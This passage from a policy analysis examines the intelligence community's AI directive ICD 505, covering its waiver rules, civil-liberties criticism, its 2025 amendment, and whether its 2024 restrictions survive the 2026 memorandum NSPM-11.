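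In late May someone begins leaking documents, and realistic testing needs two more months. Agency C wants to start at once. Its Chief AI Officer may waive the testing requirement for this system after consulting the civil liberties officer or another relevant official. The officer must find in writing, from a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, that at least one of these grounds applies:

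- following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety
- it would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations
- it would create exceptionally grave damage to national security

Agency C relies on the second ground. A general wish to adopt AI faster would be hard to fit under any of them.

The officer signs the waiver on Monday 2 June 2025 and informs the agency's leadership immediately. By Thursday 5 June the officer must report its scope, justification and evidence to the department head and the president's national security adviser. The waiver expires by 2 June 2026 unless the officer renews it. If Agency C catches the leaker in July, the officer must reassess the waiver because the conditions have changed. The other eleven practices apply throughout. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) points out that agencies cannot waive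 a prohibition, so no waiver could have let Agency C keep the two features it removed.

ICD 505 also requires Agency C to send the waiver to the IC Chief AI Officer by 5 June, unless that officer has directed otherwise. The officer makes the waiver available to ODNI's Civil Liberties and Privacy Officer. The directive does not give either officer the power to cancel the waiver.

| | AI Framework | ICD 505's own text |
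|---|---|---|
| Who grants a waiver | The agency's Chief AI Officer, who may not delegate the decision | The element, with the duty assigned to its head |
| Grounds | Three, with a written determination | None stated |
| Duration | One year at most, renewable | None stated |
| What triggers a report within three days | Granting or revoking a waiver | Issuing or renewing a waiver |
| Inventory | High-impact uses, including those under waivers; reported yearly to the national security adviser | All restricted uses and all waivers; reported to the IC Chief AI Officer on request |
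| What the public learns | Yearly totals of all waivers and of those still active, which the DNI publishes | Nothing required |

The blanks in the right-hand column matter because ICD 505 makes the grounds and the one-year limit binding only if D.5.b incorporates them. It probably does, since the clause refers to the 2024 "risk management framework" as well as to its restrictions and practices. The inventory is separate from the community's model registry and lists uses rather than models, so one model could appear several times.

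### Criticism and replies

Critics focused on oversight. In a July 2024 letter to the White House, posted by the Brennan Center (2024), civil society groups complained that the public knew little about the AI that national security agencies were deploying. When the rules came out in October, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the rules relied too much on agencies to police themselves, according to Miller's *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* (2024).

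Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI* collected more detailed reactions. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, wrote that an intelligence community that controlled its own waivers would be "grading its own homework", and regretted the lack of a mandatory external oversight board. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, suggested that a group led by the National Security Council should review high-impact operations, and that waivers should have to clear a high bar. The Framework does set a bar by requiring written grounds and banning delegation. But the national security adviser learns of a waiver only after the agency has granted it, when the system may already be running.

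Deeks also noted that NSM-25 required no reports to Congress. The Framework goes somewhat further, because civil liberties officers must include every waiver in the reports they send to Congress under a 2007 law. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center thought this requirement could be important but was waiting to see how much the reports would reveal. Patel recalled that such reports had often been "sanitized", and that oversight offices at the Department of Homeland Security had failed to stop religious profiling and the compiling of intelligence reports on journalists. Outsiders would not know whether a given programme came under the civilian or the national security rules.

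ICD 505 leaves out the Framework's requirement that the yearly report on AI oversight be public as far as secrecy allows.

Patel and Patrick Toomey of the ACLU criticised the word "solely" in the ban on targeting people for exercising their rights, because an agency can nearly always point to another reason. For example, if Agency C had kept the feature about letters to Congress and combined it with download records, its software's score would no longer have rested "solely" on the letters. The ban might then not have applied, although the minimum practices still would have.

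Toomey's other main objection was that people harmed by an AI system would get neither notice nor redress. That is largely true for the public, but the personnel safeguards make an exception for employees. An employee suspended by Agency C can expect to be told about the software and may be able to appeal. A traveller put on a watchlist partly because of similar software has no such safeguard, and the Framework gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

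Officials defended the rules mainly as a way to speed up adoption. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) argued that "uncertainty breeds caution" and that safety standards had let early railways run trains faster. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024), a senior official added that agencies experiment less when they do not know what they may do. This is a fair answer to Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, who worried in Just Security that too many limits could hold the United States back while China ignored them. It does not address the criticism of self-policing, since agencies could have both clear rules and an outside auditor. When a reporter on the call asked about commercial tools that make frequent errors, the officials pointed to system accreditation, pilot projects and a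 group of lawyers, all within the government.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in Biden's White House, was more favourable. He remained sceptical that security agencies would use AI responsibly, but thought the documents protected people more forcefully than they had to. Some civil liberties advocates came to value the rules more after President Trump rescinded NSM-25 in 2026. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, for example, credited the Framework with "concrete steps" to protect rights.

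All these comments concern the memorandum and the Framework. The 2024 critics wrote before Haines signed ICD 505, which has received far less public discussion. Their objection to self-policing also applies to the directive, although under it each waiver goes to two ODNI officials who do not work for the agency that granted it.

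## What has happened to the directive since January 2025

### The technical amendment

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI across the government, on the day he took office. Biden had issued NSM-25 to fulfil one section of that order, according to ETO AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, but the memorandum stayed in force for another sixteen months.

ODNI then amended ICD 505. An ODNI memorandum attached to the new text says the changes reflect three orders that Trump signed on 20 January 2025. One is Executive Order 14148, which revoked Executive Order 14110. The other two concern diversity programmes and "gender ideology". The handwritten date on the memorandum is illegible in the public scan. The Federation of American Scientists index gives no date either, but it shows that ODNI amended two personnel directives on 28 February and 20 March 2025,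 so ODNI may have amended ICD 505 around then.

All the substantive changes concern one official, the community's chief of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The original ODNI text required this official to ensure that work on AI complied with non-discrimination and accessibility laws, and to help reduce unintended bias. The amendment deletes both duties. The IC Chief AI Officer must still work on bias with the data and civil liberties officers and with experts from ODNI's mission integration office. The laws still apply, but the directive no longer makes anyone responsible for accessibility, such as checking that a blind analyst can use a new AI tool.

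The rest of the text on rights remains. The directive still prohibits unlawful discriminatory bias in the community's AI and requires elements to protect privacy and follow the ethics guidance. ODNI could have gone further, as it did in January 2025 when it withdrew its directives on diversity and on gender identity altogether.

The amended text also still cites NSM-25 and the AI Framework, which were then in force. It also cites Executive Order 14110, which was not, in the clause that lets an element's existing Chief AI Officer hold both posts. The outdated citation is harmless because ICD 505 itself requires every element to have such an officer. But it makes a citation in the current text poor evidence that ODNI considers the cited document to be in force.

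### ODNI's policy review

In July 2026 ODNI still listed ICD 505 among its current directives, under a notice that the community's policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction". The notice covers the whole list and doesn't name the orders that prompted the review or give an end date. A policy under review remains in force until someone changes it, so the listing is modest evidence that ODNI did not think NSPM-11 had cancelled ICD 505 in June.

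The one sign of new work on AI came on 26 March 2026, when ODNI, then led by Tulsi Gabbard, published *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026). It briefly mentioned a "policy framework, governance, and standards" that the office was developing to speed up the adoption of AI "for cybersecurity and other critical technology". Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* reported that ODNI was also trying to align systems and policies with the Defense Department.

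The release does not mention ICD 505, so the work could have been the risk framework the directive already required, a set of standards under it, or the beginning of a replacement. ODNI was still writing basic rules fourteen months after Haines signed the directive.

The same release reported a shared repository of security authorisations, which spares agencies from repeating each other's assessments of hardware and software. This could shorten the security review of an AI system, but an agency would still have to decide separately, under ICD 505, whether the system suits a particular use.

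### NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, sets AI policy for the military, the intelligence community and other agencies with a national security role. It has four "pillars":

- **Adoption.** Agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models "without delay".
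- **Adaptation.** They should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own where security or the mission rules that out.
- **Assurance.** AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it. No company may be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system that the mission depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.
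- **Accountability.** Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

The last pillar of NSPM-11 contains its only outright bans on particular uses, and they are much broader and vaguer than the nine in the AI Framework. For example, NSPM-11 does not deal with inferring people's emotions or with guessing their religion from biometric data.

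Section 3(b) requires the DNI to direct agencies to end contracts for intelligence systems, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the four pillars. The rule also covers subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, recounts the background: a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), advice to contractors from the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that the pillars will become contract terms. ICD 505 has no rule comparable to 3(b), which can exclude a supplier because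 of its conduct. The directive lets an agency reject a model because it does not suit a use.

Most of the detailed rules were still to come. These are the ones closest to the subject of ICD 505:

| Section | What officials must produce | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3(c) | A policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements | 3 September |
| 3(d) | A classified annex on sensitive issues | 3 September |
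| 4(f) | Exchanges through which agencies can share data and models | 3 October |
| 5(e) | A joint strategy for AI risk management, with baseline security practices | 3 October |
| 5(f) | Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI, for White House review | 3 October |

Section 3(c) matters most because its policy could fill the gap that the AI Framework left. The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for those systems, are responsible for the policy. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Trump had to re-establish the committee in the same month.

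The new policy should match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules are in OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). They require safeguards for high-impact AI, such as testing before deployment and impact assessments, but do not list prohibited uses. A policy modeled on them could bring back many of the 2024 minimum practices without the bans.

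The White House does not appear to have published a 3(c) policy by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though officials may have issued one without releasing it. It is also unclear whether officials met the October deadlines. The 5(e) strategy and the 5(f) testing methods go to the White House for review before publication, so the lack of a public release does not prove that they are late.

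All this would reach ICD 505 through section 3(e). Once officials have issued the guidance that section 3 calls for, the heads of intelligence agencies must update "all relevant policies and guidance" to match the memorandum, and then review them every year. The first update has no deadline. If the 3(c) policy doesn't exist yet, the duty to revise ICD 505 may not have begun.

Jay Clayton, the DNI since August, would sign a revised directive. In October Trump also put him in charge of the "Super Intelligence Force", a White House task force that will coordinate the government's engagement with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Its tasks include reaching out to consumers, religious organisations and AI companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). DiMolfetta (2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House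 AI czar*) described Clayton's role as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

None of this changes ICD 505, and no revised version appears to be public. But Clayton, who can rewrite the directive, now also helps to run the president's AI policy, and so is well placed to remove any conflict between the two and has good reason to do so.

### Do the 2024 restrictions still bind the agencies?

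Section 3(f) of NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The AI Framework, as NSM-25's companion document, almost certainly counts as associated guidance. The Framework bound intelligence agencies directly until 5 June 2026, but its prohibitions and minimum practices can now bind them only through ICD 505, which NSPM-11 does not mention.

No official source has settled whether they still do. The two readings below are analysis of the wording, not positions that ODNI or the White House has taken.

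**On one reading, the restrictions survive** because Haines made them the DNI's own rules. ICD 505 rests on the National Security Act, section 6702 and Executive Order 12333, and its authority clause does not cite NSM-25. Clause D.5.b requires the community's risk framework to include the restrictions "established in" the two 2024 documents. Those words identify a set of rules that anyone can still look up. Similarly, when a statute cites another law by title, US courts often read it as adopting that law's text as it stood when the statute was enacted, though this rule for statutes is only a loose guide to an internal directive.

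The history of NSM-25 points the same way, since it outlived the executive order behind it and Trump had to rescind it separately.

Two other parts of NSPM-11 weakly support this reading. Section 3(e) requires agencies to update their policies later, which suggests that those policies continue in the meantime. Section 7(a)(i) preserves agency heads' legal authority, which protects the DNI's power to make such rules but not necessarily each rule already made.

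**The argument that the restrictions have lapsed** depends on counting ICD 505 as "associated guidance", a term NSPM-11 does not define. The description plausibly fits, because NSM-25 ordered ODNI to issue guidance to the elements, and clause D.1.b of ICD 505 states that the directive "advances the goals and direction" of NSM-25. Taken to its limit, the argument would mean that all of ICD 505 is cancelled, which is hard to believe because Congress requires the DNI to have AI policies and much of the directive has nothing to do with NSM-25.

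A narrower, more plausible version leaves the directive in place but gives its references to the 2024 documents no effect. The word "replaces" supports this version, since the president put another policy in NSM-25's place rather than just withdrawing it. The DNI also serves under the president and could hardly keep enforcing rules that the president had rejected as too burdensome. Still, NSPM-11 objects only to "unnecessary" barriers, and it isn't obvious that a ban on guessing someone's religion from their face is one.

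The wording favours survival, at least until ODNI revises the directive. In practice, much depends on whether the IC Chief AI Officer ever issued the risk framework, and ODNI has not disclosed this. If the framework exists, the elements have a document to follow. If it doesn't, the officer still has a duty to write one, but the elements may have no list of AI restrictions in force apart from NSPM-11's few bans and their own policies. Ordinary law, including the Constitution, would still apply.

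Suppose that in late June 2026 Agency C, the hypothetical agency that scores its employees as possible leakers, wants to switch on the feature that rates how angry employees sound in their emails. If the restrictions remain in force through an existing risk framework, the agency needs a lawful and justified reason, and a suspended employee should normally learn that AI informed the decision. If the restrictions have lapsed, neither rule applies unless another law or policy imposes it. Either way, Agency C must approve the new use, test the software and audit it, and its security officers must be able to reject a score.

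Most of ICD 505 does not depend on the answer:

| Duty in ICD 505 | Does it depend on NSM-25? | What remains if the references are empty |
|---|---|---|
| Put the 2024 bans and minimum practices in the risk framework (D.5.b) | Yes | A duty to have a framework, with no minimum content |
| Perform impact assessments (D.3.e) | Partly | Assessments that follow ODNI's civil liberties guidance |
| Report waivers and list restricted uses (D.5.b) | Partly | The same duties, for any restrictions that the framework contains |
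| Share information on contractors' risky AI (D.5.g) | No, although ODNI borrowed the idea from it | All of it |
| Appoint Chief AI Officers and hold the council | No | All of it |
| Train AI only on lawful data and follow guidance on U.S. person information | No | All of it |
| Follow the ethics guidance and avoid unlawful discriminatory bias | No | All of it |
| Approve, test, audit and register AI | No | All of it |
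| Classify and label AI output | No | All of it |

The independent duties could also change. Section 3(e) applies to every relevant policy, and ODNI could decide, for example, that the clauses on unintended bias fit badly with the new ban on "ideological bias". A technical amendment would be the quickest way to delete the references to NSM-25. But ODNI's own rules require a controlling law or executive order for a technical amendment that changes substance, so ODNI would have to treat a presidential memorandum as equivalent to one.

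### The case for NSPM-11 and the objections

The administration argues that agencies need to adopt AI faster. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single vendors. NSPM-11 adds that competitors use military and intelligence AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), a growing number of people in the White House thought agencies were adopting advanced AI too slowly as the technology improved quickly and China tried to copy American models.

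The fact sheet's criticism has some merit. Following twelve practices takes time, and an agency that waits a year for approval may end up with a year-old model. But the fact sheet identifies no project that NSM-25 delayed and gives no explanation of how the memorandum made agencies dependent on one vendor. Biden's officials had also defended their rules as a way to speed up adoption.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that the new memorandum, NSPM-11, gives "lip service" to civil liberties but has nothing like the old Framework's list of prohibited uses and required safeguards. This criticism is accurate about the text as signed, although the 3(c) policy could address part of it. EPIC does not discuss ICD 505, which may have kept the restrictions in force for intelligence agencies.

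EPIC also objects to NSPM-11's reference to the privacy of "American citizens". Constitutional and privacy protections cover many noncitizens too, such as permanent residents. The phrase can't remove rights that other laws grant, and ICD 505 still uses the wider term "U.S. person". But NSPM-11's wording could influence how officials write the next set of rules.

Outside experts disagreed about how much had changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift in priority from governance to speed. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, told Breaking Defense that the change was not "a dramatic break", and approved of its emphasis on testing and control.

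The two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations were closer to Shanahan. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, reads NSPM-11 as an attempt to manage the government's dependence on technology that private companies build and own. On this view, speed and safeguards are both required, and the government now develops its own means of testing models instead of relying on voluntary tests by a civilian standards body. The memorandum leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as unlawful surveillance. Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban into law.

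Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds "more continuity than change" in the policy itself, mainly because both presidents' memoranda hold humans accountable for the use of AI. The larger doubt is whether this White House will carry out the policy. Horowitz argues that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, so Congress should watch closely. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed.

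The claim of continuity is convincing for accountability and testing. It is much weaker for the restrictions on use, because NSPM-11 replaces specific bans with general principles. For example, NSPM-11 leaves unclear whether a system may make the final decision on an asylum claim, which the AI Framework prohibits.
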